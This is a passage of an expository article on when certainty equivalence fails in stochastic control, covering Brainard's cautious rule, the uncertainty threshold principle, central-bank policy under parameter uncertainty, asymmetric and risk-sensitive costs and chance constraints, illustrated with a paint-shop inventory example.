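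Bozkurt and colleagues apply the bound to the case where every measurement is within r of the true state and the latest measurement is used as the estimate. Then η(k) is at most r every week, so the bound becomes r times a constant.

Suppose the shop has one free order left, demand is known, and each tin of final deviation costs 1. The theorem requires bounded costs, so suppose also that the stock and the orders stay within finite limits. Here κ is 0 before the order and 1 at the end, and μ and G are both 1. The bracket is r + (r + r) = 3r, so the loss is at most 6r. If counts can be off by two tins, r = 2 and the bound is 12. The shop's actual loss can't exceed 2, because it orders enough to cancel the counted deviation and so ends within two tins of its target.

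The bound is loose for several reasons:

- It assumes the least favourable record and the steepest slope in every week.
- It may count one error repeatedly. In the example, the same miscount enters three times, and the factor 2 doubles the result.
- It measures how wrong the predicted costs are, although only differences between controls affect the decision. If the final cost were the square of the deviation and the estimate were the conditional mean, the loss would be zero, but the bound would still be positive.
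- It can grow quickly with the horizon. Bozkurt and colleagues bound the slope of the value function by G(k) ≤ κ + μG(k+1), which does not allow for feedback. With κ = 1 and μ = 1.2, this gives a slope of about 1,180 over 30 weeks, even if a good controller would keep the state close to its target.

The rate, however, can be exact. If the clerk always counts r tins too many, a shop that knows this can correct for it and end on target. A shop that trusts the count ends r tins short and loses r. With a squared cost it would lose r², because the error in its order is still r but the cost is flat near the target. If it also used the conditional mean instead of the raw count, it would lose nothing. For other smooth costs, a single decision based on the conditional mean gives a loss of order r⁴, by the argument of the one-week example.

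A linear bound is therefore compatible with the fourth-order result. It has to cover costs with kinks and biased estimates, which can cause losses proportional to r, but the loss in a smoother problem can be smaller than the bound. The two results also concern different uncertainties. If the measurements are exact, the bound of Bozkurt and colleagues is zero however large the disturbances are, because the policy already accounts for them. Messerer and colleagues assume exact measurements and study what happens when the policy ignores the disturbances.

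The same formula covers occasional gross errors. If a measurement is usually within r of the true value but, whatever has happened before, has a probability of at most p of being further off, by up to R, then (1 − p)r + pR replaces r. With r = 1, R = 50 and p = 0.02, this is 1.98, so a 2% chance of a gross error almost doubles the bound. The bound holds for errors of any size, unlike a rate derived for small noise.

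The bound limits the loss in the same way when a sensor reports the state only if it differs from the forecast by more than r, because the estimate is then never more than r away from the state.

### A controller that never pays for a measurement

The paid recount from the first section, which a certainty-equivalent shop never buys, is a useful test of the bound.

Suppose the shop in the last example can pay 2 for an exact recount before it orders. Its true stock is equally likely to be ten tins above or below the estimate. Without a recount, its expected final deviation is 10, whatever it orders. A recount brings its total cost down to 2. The certainty-equivalent shop does not recount, so it loses 8. This is still within the bound, which is 6 × 10 = 60 by the calculation in the previous example. The option of a recount does not reduce η, because η refers to the least favourable record, which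 is one without a recount.

The price of the recount is the same for every stock level, so it does not affect the slopes or appear in the bound. If the price fell to almost nothing, the loss would rise to almost 10, but the bound would still be 60. If instead the error were only one tin, the bound would be 6, even though the shop would be right not to pay 2 for a recount. The bound therefore cannot show whether a measurement is worth buying, because that depends on how its price compares with the value of the information.

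The bound limits how much the shop could save by buying a recount. The certainty-equivalent shop never buys one, so its loss includes whatever a recount would have saved, and the whole loss is at most the bound. If the bound is less than the extra cost the shop will tolerate, the shop can safely ignore recounts.

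## Uncertain effects of the control and the case for caution

So far the paint shop has received exactly what it ordered. Suppose instead that its supplier delivers either half or one and a half times the order, with equal probability. The delivery is then b·u, where u is the order and the coefficient b has mean 1 and variance 0.25. This is multiplicative noise, which means randomness in a coefficient that multiplies the state or the control. Certainty equivalence fails here because the variance of the delivery, 0.25u², grows with the order.

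### Brainard's rule

The economist William Brainard studied this problem for governments that do not know how strongly the economy will respond to their policies. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, found that the best policy then differs significantly from the best policy under certainty. In the simplest case, a decision maker wants y = bu to hit a target y* and pays the square of the miss. With β for the mean of b and v for its variance,

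E(bu − y*)² = (βu − y*)² + v·u².

The first term is the square of the average miss, and the second is the variance of the outcome. A certainty-equivalent controller minimises only the first and sets u = y*/β. Minimising the sum gives

u = βy*/(β² + v).

This is always the smaller of the two. The first term is flat at u = y*/β, so a slightly smaller control hardly changes the average miss but immediately lowers the variance.

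Suppose the shop is ten tins short and there is no other uncertainty. If it orders 10, it receives 5 or 15 and misses by five either way, so its expected loss is 25. If it follows Brainard's rule and orders 8, it receives 4 or 12 and misses by six or two, so its expected loss is 20. The smaller order leaves the shop two tins short on average but reduces the variance.

The size of the correction depends only on the ratio of the standard deviation of b to its mean. If the ratio is 20 per cent, the shop should order about 4 per cent less than the deterministic model's solution. At 50 per cent it should order a fifth less, and at 100 per cent half as much. The extra cost of certainty equivalence is v²y*²/(β²(β² + v)), which for small v is proportional to the fourth power of the standard deviation, as in the smooth problems of the previous section.

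For large v the loss is a different matter. Once the standard deviation of b exceeds its mean, the certainty-equivalent control is worse than doing nothing. With a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.25, it orders 100 tins to make up a shortage of ten, at an expected loss of 2,500. Ordering nothing would cost 100, and the best order of 3.8 tins costs 96. Åström (1975), in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, describes the same contrast in controllers that estimate b while running: when the estimate is close to zero, the certainty-equivalent controller makes very large corrections and the cautious one makes very small ones. (Such a cautious controller may then learn little about b, a problem for a later section.)

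Uncertainty about b is also a reason to use more than one instrument. Suppose a second supplier is as unreliable as the first, and their deliveries vary independently. In the deterministic model, every split of the order is equally good. But an equal split halves the variance of the total delivery, so the best total order rises to 8.9 tins and the expected loss falls from 20 to 11.1.

### Coefficients that change every week

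Over several weeks, this week's order also affects next week's problem. Let

x(k+1) = a(k)x(k) + b(k)u(k) + w(k),

with a weekly cost of Qx² + Ru². The coefficients a and b take new random values each week, independent of the past, and the shop learns them only after ordering. The disturbance w has mean zero and is uncorrelated with both. Past deliveries therefore say nothing about the next one, whereas a constant b could be learned.

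If next week's value function is Px² plus a constant, its expected value is

P·[ E(a²)x² + 2E(ab)xu + E(b²)u² ] + P·E(w²) + a constant.

Adding Ru² and minimising gives u = −Lx, with

L = P·E(ab) / (R + P·E(b²)),

and this week's coefficient is

P(k) = Q + P·E(a²) − L·P·E(ab),

where P on the right belongs to the following week. This is the Riccati recursion with averages of products in place of products of averages. For vectors, E(A'PA), E(A'PB) and E(B'PB) likewise replace A'PA, A'PB and B'PB.

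The best control is still linear in the state, and the additive noise still does not affect the choice of control, but the variances of the coefficients do because E(b²) = β² + v. In the general test, the gap between the expected future cost and the deterministic model's cost contains the term P·v·u², which varies with the control.

When orders are free, R = 0 and P cancels from the gain, leaving L = E(ab)/E(b²). With a = 1, the shop applies Brainard's rule every week. If it starts ten tins short, it orders 8 and ends the week two short on average. It then orders 1.6 to cover a shortfall of two, and so on. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* derives gradual adjustment of this kind as the best response to shocks. The shop adjusts gradually because its stock carries over from week to week and each order changes that stock by an uncertain amount. In Brainard's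 one-period problem, the advice is to do less in total rather than to spread the same amount over time.

A random delivery also creates a dual effect if the shop cannot count its stock or check what arrived, because a larger order leaves the shop less certain of its stock the following week.

### The uncertainty threshold

Caution cannot compensate for unlimited uncertainty. Take

x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + b(k)u(k),

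where b has mean 1 and variance v and control is free. Without control, a deviation grows by 10 per cent a period. The certainty-equivalent rule u = −1.1x removes it on average, but leaves a random remainder of 1.1(1 − b)x. The mean square of the state is therefore multiplied by 1.21v each period, and stays bounded only if v is below 1/1.21, or about 0.83.

The cautious rule is u = −1.1x/(1 + v). It multiplies the mean square by

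1.21·v/(1 + v),

which is below 1 as long as v is below 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

| Variance of b | Certainty-equivalent gain | Growth factor of the mean square | Cautious gain | Growth factor of the mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.42 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 4.84 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 6.05 | 0.18 | 1.01 |

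At a variance of 0.25, the choice of rule makes little difference. At a variance of 2, certainty-equivalent control multiplies the mean square by almost 7,000 over ten periods, while cautious control reduces it to about an eighth of its initial value. At a variance of 5, the mean square grows even under the best rule.

Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*, showed with a scalar example that an infinite-horizon problem of this kind has no solution once the uncertainty exceeds a certain level. The general threshold for one state variable involves the number

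m = E(a²) − (E(ab))²/E(b²).

To see why, look at the last term of the recursion for P, which is what control saves. It equals P²(E(ab))²/(R + P·E(b²)), and this is never more than P(E(ab))²/E(b²). It follows that

P(k) ≥ Q + m·P(k+1).

If m is 1 or more and Q is positive, each additional period raises P by at least Q, so P grows without limit as the horizon lengthens. Since P(0)x² is the lowest cost that any policy can achieve without additive noise, no controller, linear or otherwise, keeps the infinite-horizon cost finite. If m is below 1, the rule u = −x·E(ab)/E(b²) multiplies the mean square by m each period, and the total cost is finite. With additive noise, the same holds for the average cost per period. *Further results on the uncertainty threshold principle* (Ku and Athans, 1977) extended the analysis to a specific problem with several variables.

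When a and b are independent,

m = var(a) + E(a)²·v/(β² + v).

No control can remove the first part. The second part approaches E(a)² as v grows, because the best control shrinks towards zero and the system behaves as if uncontrolled. Uncertainty about b therefore creates a threshold only if the mean square would grow without control. If E(a²) is below 1, the mean square stays bounded without any control.

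The threshold concerns the mean square, and individual paths can behave differently. At a variance of 5, suppose b is 3.24 or −1.24 with equal probability. The cautious rule then multiplies the deviation by 0.51 or 1.33 at each step. One step of each reduces the deviation to 0.67 of its starting value, so on a typical path it shrinks toward zero. The mean square still grows because of rare paths on which the larger multiplier occurs much more often than the smaller one.

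Discounting raises the threshold for an optimal rule to exist, but not the threshold for stability. In *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle*, Ku, Athans and Varaiya (1977) proved that with a discount factor γ, an optimal rule exists exactly when m is below 1/γ. With γ = 0.95, the example has an optimal rule for variances up to about 6.7. For variances between 4.8 and 6.7, that rule does not stabilize the system. The expected square of the state grows, but its weight in the total cost shrinks faster.

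Ku and colleagues add that optimality and stability do not conflict when the coefficients are known. That is too strong if control is heavily penalised. With known coefficients a = 1.1 and b = 1, weights Q = 1 and R = 100, and a discount factor of 0.5, the optimal rule corrects so little that the deviation grows by almost 9 per cent a period. A value of m below 1 guarantees that some rule stabilises the system, but the optimal rule under discounting may not.

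### When uncertainty calls for stronger action

Brainard's rule recommends a smaller control because, in his simplest case, the outcome is certain if u is zero. That need not be so. Let y = bu + w, where w has mean zero and covariance c with b. The variance of the outcome is now

v·u² + 2c·u + var(w),

which is smallest at u = −c/v. The best control becomes

u = (βy* − c)/(β² + v).

This control is a weighted average of y*/β, which hits the target on average, and −c/v, which makes the outcome least uncertain. The weights are β² and v. Caution in general means moving towards the least uncertain outcome, which may require a larger control.

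Suppose the shop's supplier and its customers both follow the building trade. In busy weeks the supplier delivers one and a half times the order, but customers buy ten tins more than usual. In quiet weeks the supplier delivers half, and customers buy ten fewer. The covariance is −5, and an order of 20 would remove all uncertainty, since the stock would rise by 20 tins relative to plan in either kind of week. To make up a shortage of ten, the shop should order 12:

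| Order | Result in a busy week | Result in a quiet week | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 14 | 40 |
| 10 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 20 |

A shop that knew the variance of b but overlooked the covariance would order 8 and do much worse than a certainty-equivalent shop. Brainard noted that covariances can change the result, according to Pinkwart's *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2010).

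Randomness in a can also justify a stronger response, even without any covariance. A deviation of x in one period adds var(a)·x² to the variance in the next, which is a reason to keep deviations small.

In the recursion, a higher var(a) raises P, which raises the gain when control is penalized (R > 0). Suppose a has mean 1, b is exactly 1, and Q = R = 1. Over an infinite horizon, the gain is 0.618 if a is certain, 0.693 if its variance is 0.25, and 0.781 if its variance is 0.5. As the variance approaches the threshold of 1, the gain approaches 1, which would remove the whole expected deviation. With no penalty (R = 0), the gain is already 1 whatever the variance, so uncertainty about a has no effect on the decision.

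The economist Ulf Söderström found the same pattern in monetary policy in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (2002). Here a corresponds to the persistence of inflation, the share of this period's inflation that carries over into the next. When persistence is uncertain, a central bank may do best to respond more strongly to shocks, because this reduces uncertainty about future inflation. Uncertainty about the other parameters weakens the response. In his model, the interest rate affects output one period later, and output affects inflation one period after that. The stronger response appears only if the bank also wants to limit fluctuations in output, a goal that conflicts with fighting inflation. If it cares about inflation alone, the policy is certainty-equivalent, as with free control.

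This seemed to contradict Craine's 1979 finding that uncertain dynamics call for tighter policy even with a single target variable. Pinkwart traced the difference to how the variables are measured in each model. In Söderström's model, the random coefficient a multiplies inflation's deviation from its target and is independent of the inflation shock. If a instead multiplies inflation itself, rewriting the model in deviations from a target π* adds (a − 1)π* to the shock. The coefficient and the shock then have covariance π*·var(a), and certainty equivalence fails.

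To illustrate the effect with a simplified model, suppose next period's inflation is *a* times current inflation, plus an amount the bank chooses, plus an unrelated shock, where *a* is random with variance 0.1. The bank minimises squared deviations from a 2 per cent target, with almost no discounting.

If *a* multiplies inflation itself, uncertainty is smallest at zero inflation, and under the recursion the bank aims for (1 − 0.1)·2 = 1.8 per cent. If *a* multiplies the deviation from 2 per cent, uncertainty is smallest on target, and the bank aims for exactly 2. The bank responds equally strongly to a rise in inflation in both cases, and only the level of its policy differs. In this literature, "more aggressive" can therefore mean either a tighter policy on average, as in Craine, or a stronger reaction to each shock, as in Söderström when output fluctuations are penalised.

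Pinkwart does not say which model is correct, because that depends on the actual covariance. The difference between the models matters when the inflation target changes, as it would have under the 2010 proposal by Blanchard and colleagues to raise targets from 2 to 4 per cent. Pinkwart shows that if the uncertain coefficient multiplies deviations from the old target, the bank should set a higher interest rate at the new target than the deterministic model recommends when the target has been raised, and a lower one when it has been cut.

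In richer models, a stronger response is not always optimal. *Optimal discretionary policy and uncertainty about inflation persistence* uses a model estimated for the euro area and finds that reacting more strongly to some shocks may be optimal, depending on the central bank's objective. In the cases where certainty equivalence failed in that model, inflation returned to equilibrium slightly more gradually when persistence was uncertain.

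### Brainard's advice to central banks

Central bankers often cite Brainard as a reason for moving gradually. Sanjay Malhotra, the governor of the Reserve Bank of India, still lists Brainard's rule among the bank's guiding principles. In *Reserve Bank of India's role in India's growth and navigating global challenges*, he says that a bank that is unsure how much its instrument will achieve should change it by less.

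*Monetary Policy, Uncertainty, and Communications* (Garga, Herbst and colleagues, 2025), a review prepared for the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, describes certainty equivalence and Brainard's rule as useful benchmarks that offer limited practical guidance. It concludes that greater uncertainty sometimes calls for more forceful action. Its leading example is uncertainty about how persistent inflation is, especially when inflation is already far from target. Lorie Logan, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, told a conference panel on economic uncertainty that a central bank unsure how much stimulus a rate cut will provide may do best to take small steps and learn from them, whereas uncertainty about inflation's persistence can justify larger moves (Logan, 2025). Her case for small steps includes learning, which Brainard's one-period rule leaves out.

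In *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024) studied the inflation that followed the pandemic and calculated an interest-rate path for the European Central Bank as of early 2023. In their baseline forecast, the policy rate peaked at 3.7 per cent. A policy designed to guard against high persistence would have raised the peak by up to 0.6 percentage points. Waiting to find out whether persistence was high could also do harm, because the bank might then have to tighten much more sharply.

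These figures do not measure the correction that Söderström's approach would give, because Brandao-Marques and colleagues guard against the worst case, whereas Söderström minimises expected loss. The probability of high persistence therefore does not affect their choice of policy. Their argument also rests on estimates that wrongly assuming high persistence does modest harm, while wrongly assuming low persistence can do great harm. A bank that minimised expected loss would also take account of this difference, but would weight the harm in each case by its probability.

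Another objection to caution applies even when only the effect of the interest rate is uncertain, as in Brainard's own case. BasisPoint Insight's *Hasn’t Central Banking Moved Beyond Brainard?* (2026) reports a 2023 Banque de France paper on a "cautiousness bias". If businesses and workers see that the central bank responds weakly to shocks, they expect higher inflation, and their expectations push inflation up. Garga and colleagues cite the same work for the point that caution can destabilise an economy in which people look far enough ahead.

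A small example shows how this can reverse Brainard's result. Suppose inflation, measured in tenths of a percentage point from target, equals a shock of 10, plus 0.9 times the inflation the public expects, minus b·u, where b again has mean 1 and variance 0.25. The public sees the shock and knows how the bank behaves. If the bank always offsets the whole expected deviation, the public expects inflation to be on target, so the bank sets u = 10 and the expected loss is 25.

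If the bank follows Brainard's rule, it takes the public's expectations as given and leaves a fifth of the total pressure T in place. The public foresees this, so T satisfies T = 10 + 0.9·0.2T. The pressure therefore rises to 12.2, and expected inflation is 2.4. The bank sets u = 9.8, almost as much as the certainty-equivalent bank, but its expected loss is 29.7.

A bank that could commit in advance to a response would account for the response's effect on expectations. It would set u to 9.98 and expect a loss of 24.9, so Brainard's correction would almost disappear. The reversal depends on how strongly expectations affect inflation. If the weight on expectations were below about 0.53 instead of 0.9, the bank that follows Brainard's rule would again do better than the certainty-equivalent bank.

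## Costs that are not quadratic, constraints and attitudes to risk

Brainard's loss was quadratic, and certainty equivalence failed because the control multiplied a random coefficient. It can also fail with purely additive noise if the cost is not quadratic or if the state or control is constrained. In both cases the curvature of the value function varies, and so does the cost that noise adds.

### When a shortage costs more than a surplus

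Suppose the paint shop must stock up for a week in which demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 tins. Each missing tin costs 9 in lost business, and each surplus tin costs 1 to store. If the shop plans for the mean demand, it orders 50 tins. Half the time it is short by an average of 25 tins, and half the time it has an average surplus of 25. The expected cost is 112.5 + 12.5 = 125.

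An extra tin saves 9 if demand exceeds the order q, and costs 1 otherwise. The shop should therefore increase its order until

9·(1 − q/100) = q/100,

which gives q = 90. It then runs short only one week in ten, and its expected cost is 4.5 + 40.5 = 45. In the deterministic model, ordering 50 costs nothing and ordering 90 costs 40. The noise therefore adds 125 to the cost of the first order and only 5 to the cost of the second.

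A shop that planned for a demand of 90 as if it were certain would order the right amount. Many other losses also have a suitable single number, but the number depends on the loss. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) lists the best choices for several common losses, and *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018) adds the expectile, which is best when squared errors have unequal weights.

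| Loss | Best number to plan with | Value for demand between 0 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 50 |
| Absolute error | Median | 50 |
| 9 per missing tin, 1 per surplus tin | 90 per cent quantile | 90 |
| The same weights on squared errors | Expectile | 75 |

Percentage errors, which are popular in sales forecasting, push the forecast down instead. If demand is uniform between 10 and 100, the forecast with the smallest expected percentage error is about 32, although the mean is 55. An error of ten tins is a much larger percentage of a low demand than of a high one.

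The forecaster therefore has to know the ratio of the two costs, which ends the division of labour between forecasting and optimisation that Simon and Theil made possible. If storage became three times as expensive, the right number would fall from 90 to 75. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* instead recommends reporting the whole distribution, and treats the choice of a single number as a decision that depends on the costs.

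### Saving for an uncertain income

Economists have studied the same failure in households that do not know their future income. Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, used a model with two periods. A household has total wealth h, which includes the income it expects to earn later. It consumes c now and h − c + y in the second period, where y is an income surprise with mean zero. Suppose that the interest rate is zero and that the household values consumption in both periods by the same utility function u. At the best c, moving a little consumption from one period to the other makes no difference:

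u'(c) = E u'(h − c + y).

If u is quadratic, marginal utility u' is a straight line, so y averages out and the household consumes h/2, as it would with a certain income. In 1978 the economist Robert Hall applied quadratic utility to a household planning over many periods. Johns Hopkins University's *The Random Walk Model of Consumption* derives Hall's result that if the interest rate exactly offsets the household's impatience, expected consumption next period equals consumption now, so nothing the household knows today helps to predict the change in consumption.

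If u' is convex, meaning that the third derivative of u is positive, the surprise raises the right-hand side, because a bad surprise increases marginal utility by more than an equally large good one reduces it. The household restores the balance by consuming less now. *Saving and Uncertainty* (Leland, 1968) identified this condition for precautionary saving. Disliking risk is not enough, since a household with quadratic utility dislikes risk but does not save because of it.

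Kimball measured the strength of the motive by −u'''/u'', which he called prudence. A small risk has about the same effect on first-period consumption as a certain loss of wealth equal to prudence times half the variance of the risk.

With exponential utility and normally distributed income, this is exact. Let u'(c) = exp(−ac), where a measures risk aversion, and let y have variance v. Since E exp(−ay) = exp(a²v/2), the condition becomes

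−ac = −a(h − c) + a²v/2, so c = h/2 − av/4.

Uncertainty therefore adds av/4 to saving. With h = 100, a = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 10, the household consumes 47.5 instead of 50. It would give up 5 units of wealth to eliminate the risk. If it keeps the risk but still consumes 50, the mistake is equivalent to losing only another 0.62 units of wealth. For small risks, this second loss is proportional to v², the fourth power of the standard deviation, as in other smooth problems.

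The correction can be much larger over a lifetime. Johns Hopkins University's *Consumption with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion (CARA) Utility* solves the problem for an infinite horizon with only permanent income shocks. By its formula, uncertainty reduces current consumption by av/(2r), where r is the interest rate and v the variance of each period's shock. At an interest rate of 4 per cent this is 12.5av, fifty times the two-period figure. The amount is the same for rich and poor households, a peculiarity of exponential utility.

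Data do not favour the quadratic case. *A Reappraisal of Recent Tests of the Permanent Income Hypothesis* re-examined Hall's data and rejected the random walk, because changes in consumption were positively correlated over time. The data did fit a random walk in the logarithm of consumption, which is implied by logarithmic utility, a function with a positive third derivative. This result supports a different utility function but does not measure precautionary saving. Direct estimates of such saving vary: Ventura and Horioka (2025), in *Do Non-Prudent Consumers Ever Engage in Precautionary Saving*, cite one that attributes 56 per cent of US household saving to income risk and another that attributes 32 to 50 per cent of wealth to it.

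Ventura and Horioka also argue that prudence is neither necessary nor sufficient for precautionary saving once households can trade other assets. In their first example, a household with quadratic utility has an income of 4 now and either 4 + ε or 4 − ε later, with equal odds. It sells a promise to pay 2ε in the good case, receives ε for it now, and stores the money. It then has 4 to consume later in either case. They count the stored ε as precautionary saving, although the household's consumption is still certainty-equivalent because it consumes 4 now with or without the risk.

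In their second example, a household has logarithmic utility and an income of 10 now and 4 ± ε later. Without insurance, it saves 3 if ε = 0 and about 3.6 if ε = 3. If it can insure at a fair price, it consumes 7 in both periods whatever ε is. Fair insurance removes the risk, so the deterministic consumption plan is correct even for a prudent household.

### Constraints on the control

A constraint can break certainty equivalence even if the cost is quadratic. Take the example with two weekly orders and all cost weights equal to 1, but suppose that the supplier no longer accepts returns. In the last week the shop orders half of any shortage, and nothing if it has too much. Noise still adds only a constant, so the deterministic order is optimal. But, leaving out that constant, the value function of that week is now

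1.5x² if x is below zero, and 2x² if x is above zero.

It is no longer a single quadratic. Being overstocked costs more than being short, because the shop cannot correct it. With surprises of +2 or −2 tins, this affects some of the first week's orders:

| Starting stock | Deterministic order | Best order |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 6 | 6 |
| −5 | 3 | 3 |
| −3 | 1.8 | 1.73 |
| −1 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

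A shop that starts ten tins short orders six, and is between two and six tins short after the surprise. Only one of the two quadratics applies, so the usual argument for certainty equivalence holds. A shop that starts one tin short may end up on either side of the target, and should order less than certainty equivalence prescribes to avoid a surplus. The loss from using certainty equivalence is small here, at most about 0.08 when the total expected cost is about 11.

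*Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* studies linear systems with quadratic costs, linear constraints and bounded additive noise. Its certainty-equivalent controller satisfies the constraints for every possible disturbance but ignores the noise when calculating the cost. The paper proves that this controller is always optimal when only one decision remains. For longer horizons, it gives an algorithm that finds a part of the state space where the controller is still optimal.

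The algorithm works backward. The constraints divide the states into regions with flat boundaries, and in each region the value function is a single quadratic. For an earlier week, the algorithm looks for states from which the deterministic control keeps the next state within one region, whatever the disturbance. It discards states where the control had to change just to stay inside the region. Certainty equivalence is guaranteed to hold in the remaining states, though it may hold elsewhere too. In the example, the algorithm would miss starting stocks between 0 and 2, where ordering nothing is right even though the next stock may fall in either region.

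The amount of computation the method needs grows quickly with the number of decisions. For five batteries connected in a ring, the number of regions rose from 211 with one decision to 8,684 with three, and the computation took almost 18 hours. Exploiting the symmetry of the ring reduced this to 904 regions and about four and a half hours.

The paper's most practical example is an office building in Berkeley, California, where water heats or cools a concrete slab. The outside temperature may differ from the forecast by up to 5°F, and the controller plans 24 hours ahead. Certainty equivalence was optimal over almost the entire operating range. In the fitted model, a forecast error of 5°F changes the room temperature by only about 0.01°F in an hour, so it can rarely move the building from one region to another.

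### Safety margins and chance constraints

Ignoring noise in the constraints is more dangerous. Suppose fire regulations limit the shop to 100 tins, and surprises in demand are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 tins. A planner that checks only the average path may aim for exactly 100 and will then break the limit half the time.

The usual remedy is to plan with a stricter limit. If surprises cannot exceed some bound, a margin of that size guarantees compliance. Normally distributed surprises have no bound, so engineers use a chance constraint, which requires compliance with at least a given probability. To comply with 95 per cent probability in the coming week, the shop needs a margin of 1.645 standard deviations and should aim for at most 91.8 tins. The calculation is similar to the one that gave an order of 90 in the first example, with the required probability replacing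 the cost ratio.

The margin needed in later weeks depends on feedback. A fixed plan needs twice the first week's margin after four weeks, but a shop that corrects each surprise as it comes can keep the margin unchanged. A plan that doesn't allow for later corrections may therefore be far too cautious.

*Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* converts a chance constraint into a bounded problem. It chooses a range for each week's disturbance so that all N disturbances stay within their ranges with the required probability, then plans as if no disturbance could fall outside its range. The ranges are symmetric, so the mean is unchanged. To achieve 95 per cent probability over ten weeks, each range must contain its week's disturbance with a probability of about 99.5 per cent, which requires a margin of 2.8 standard deviations, or 14 tins.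 This margin is larger than the one needed to meet a 95 per cent requirement in each week separately, and the paper acknowledges that the method is conservative. If the shop knew only the variance of demand, Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution, would give a margin of 70 tins.

Adding a margin to the constraints makes a deterministic plan safer but does not correct its costs. The battery controller sold its energy too early even though its constraints already allowed for every possible imbalance. Replacing a hard limit with a steep penalty does not avoid the difficulty either, as Messerer and colleagues found when disturbances became large enough to push the system into the penalized region.

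### An exponential cost

So far the controller has minimised expected cost. A shop close to bankruptcy may also care how much the cost varies. In 1973 the control theorist David Jacobson kept the linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic cost C, but minimised the expected exponential of the cost. In the form used here, the risk-adjusted cost is

(2/t)·log E exp(tC/2).

When t is close to zero, this is approximately E(C) + (t/4)·var(C), so a positive t represents aversion to risk and a negative t represents a preference for it. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive Utility* point out that linear and exponential criteria are the only ones for which adding a fixed amount to every possible cost adds the same amount to the adjusted cost. Under these criteria, a shop that observes its stock can therefore ignore the costs it has already incurred.

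Suppose that next week's value function is Px² plus a constant, and let z again be the stock that an order would produce without noise. If the surprise w is normal with variance v, then

E exp( tP(z + w)²/2 ) = (1 − tvP)^(−1/2) · exp( ½·t·z²·P/(1 − tvP) ).

The first factor does not depend on the order. The second has the same form as without noise, except that P/(1 − tvP) replaces P. The rest of the backward step is unchanged, so the best control is still linear in the state, but its gain now depends on the noise variance. For vectors, (P⁻¹ − tW)⁻¹ replaces the matrix P. *Advancing Trajectory Optimization with Approximate Inference* (2021) gives the same formula with the opposite sign for t.

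In the example with two orders, free returns and v = 1, the last P is 1. With t = 0.5, the adjusted value is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and the last gain rises from 0.5 to 2/(1 + 2), or 0.67. The change in the first gain is larger:

| Risk parameter t | First gain | Last gain |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

A stronger correction makes the cost less variable, because a surprise changes a quadratic cost more when the stock is already far from target. If the shop starts ten tins above target, the policy for t = 0.5 raises the expected cost from 162.5 to 186.5 but cuts the standard deviation of the cost from about 13 to 4.

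When tvP reaches 1, the expected exponential is infinite whatever the shop orders, because the exponential grows at least as fast as the normal distribution's tails shrink. Peter Whittle, who developed much of this theory, called this neurotic breakdown. With one order left, it happens at t = 1. *Risk Sensitive Utility* places it at the value of t where the formula for the control becomes infinite, which would be t = 2 here, but the expectation is already infinite from t = 1.

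The critical value falls as the horizon lengthens and P grows, from 0.59 with two orders towards 0.5 with many. It is lower without feedback. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) gives a condition for controls fixed in advance, which puts the critical value at only 0.38 in the two-order example. The expectation would never become infinite if surprises were bounded, so the breakdown depends on the far tails of the assumed distribution, and a shop usually has little evidence about those.

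### Whittle's pessimistic forecasts

Ordinary certainty equivalence fails under the exponential cost, but Whittle found a version that holds. Instead of averaging over the surprise, let an imaginary opponent choose it to maximise

P(z + w)² − w²/(tv).

The opponent wants to raise the cost but has to pay for choosing an implausible surprise. The maximum is at

w = z·tvP/(1 − tvP),

and its value is Pz²/(1 − tvP), the same quadratic that the expectation produced. This works because an integral of the exponential of a quadratic equals a constant times the exponential at its peak. The shop can therefore solve a deterministic problem, provided that it sets future surprises to these pessimistic values instead of their means. As t approaches zero, implausible surprises become prohibitively expensive for the opponent, who then chooses the mean.

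With t = 0.5 and ten tins too many, the pessimistic surprises are +4.5 in the first week and +1.8 in the second. Substituting these into the rule for disturbances known in advance, u(0) = −0.6(x(0) + w(0)) − 0.2w(1), gives −9.1, which matches the gain of 0.91 in the table. The optimisation is unchanged except for the forecasts.

Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, interpret the same rule differently. Their decision maker may be indifferent to risk but does not trust the model, and wants a rule that still works if the mean of the disturbances differs from the one assumed. The term w²/(tv) limits how wrong the model might be, and a higher t means less trust. They emphasise that optimising and forecasting remain separate steps. But the separation is weaker than Simon's and Theil's, because P appears in the pessimistic forecast, so a forecaster needs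 to know the costs.

Whittle extended the principle to noisy measurements in *The risk-sensitive certainty equivalence principle* (1986). The imaginary opponent can now also choose the true state, with a penalty that depends on how far that state is from what the data suggest. Suppose the shop has one order left, costs depend only on that order and the final stock, and t = 0.5 and v = 1 as before. If the shop's estimate of its stock has an error variance of 0.5, the best order is −0.8 times the estimate. If the shop could see its true stock, the factor would be −0.67, so a less accurate count calls for a stronger correction. In the ordinary problem, the factor would be −0.5 in both cases. *iRiSC* (2021) notes that when the problem covers several weeks, a single backward recursion is no longer enough to find the optimal control.

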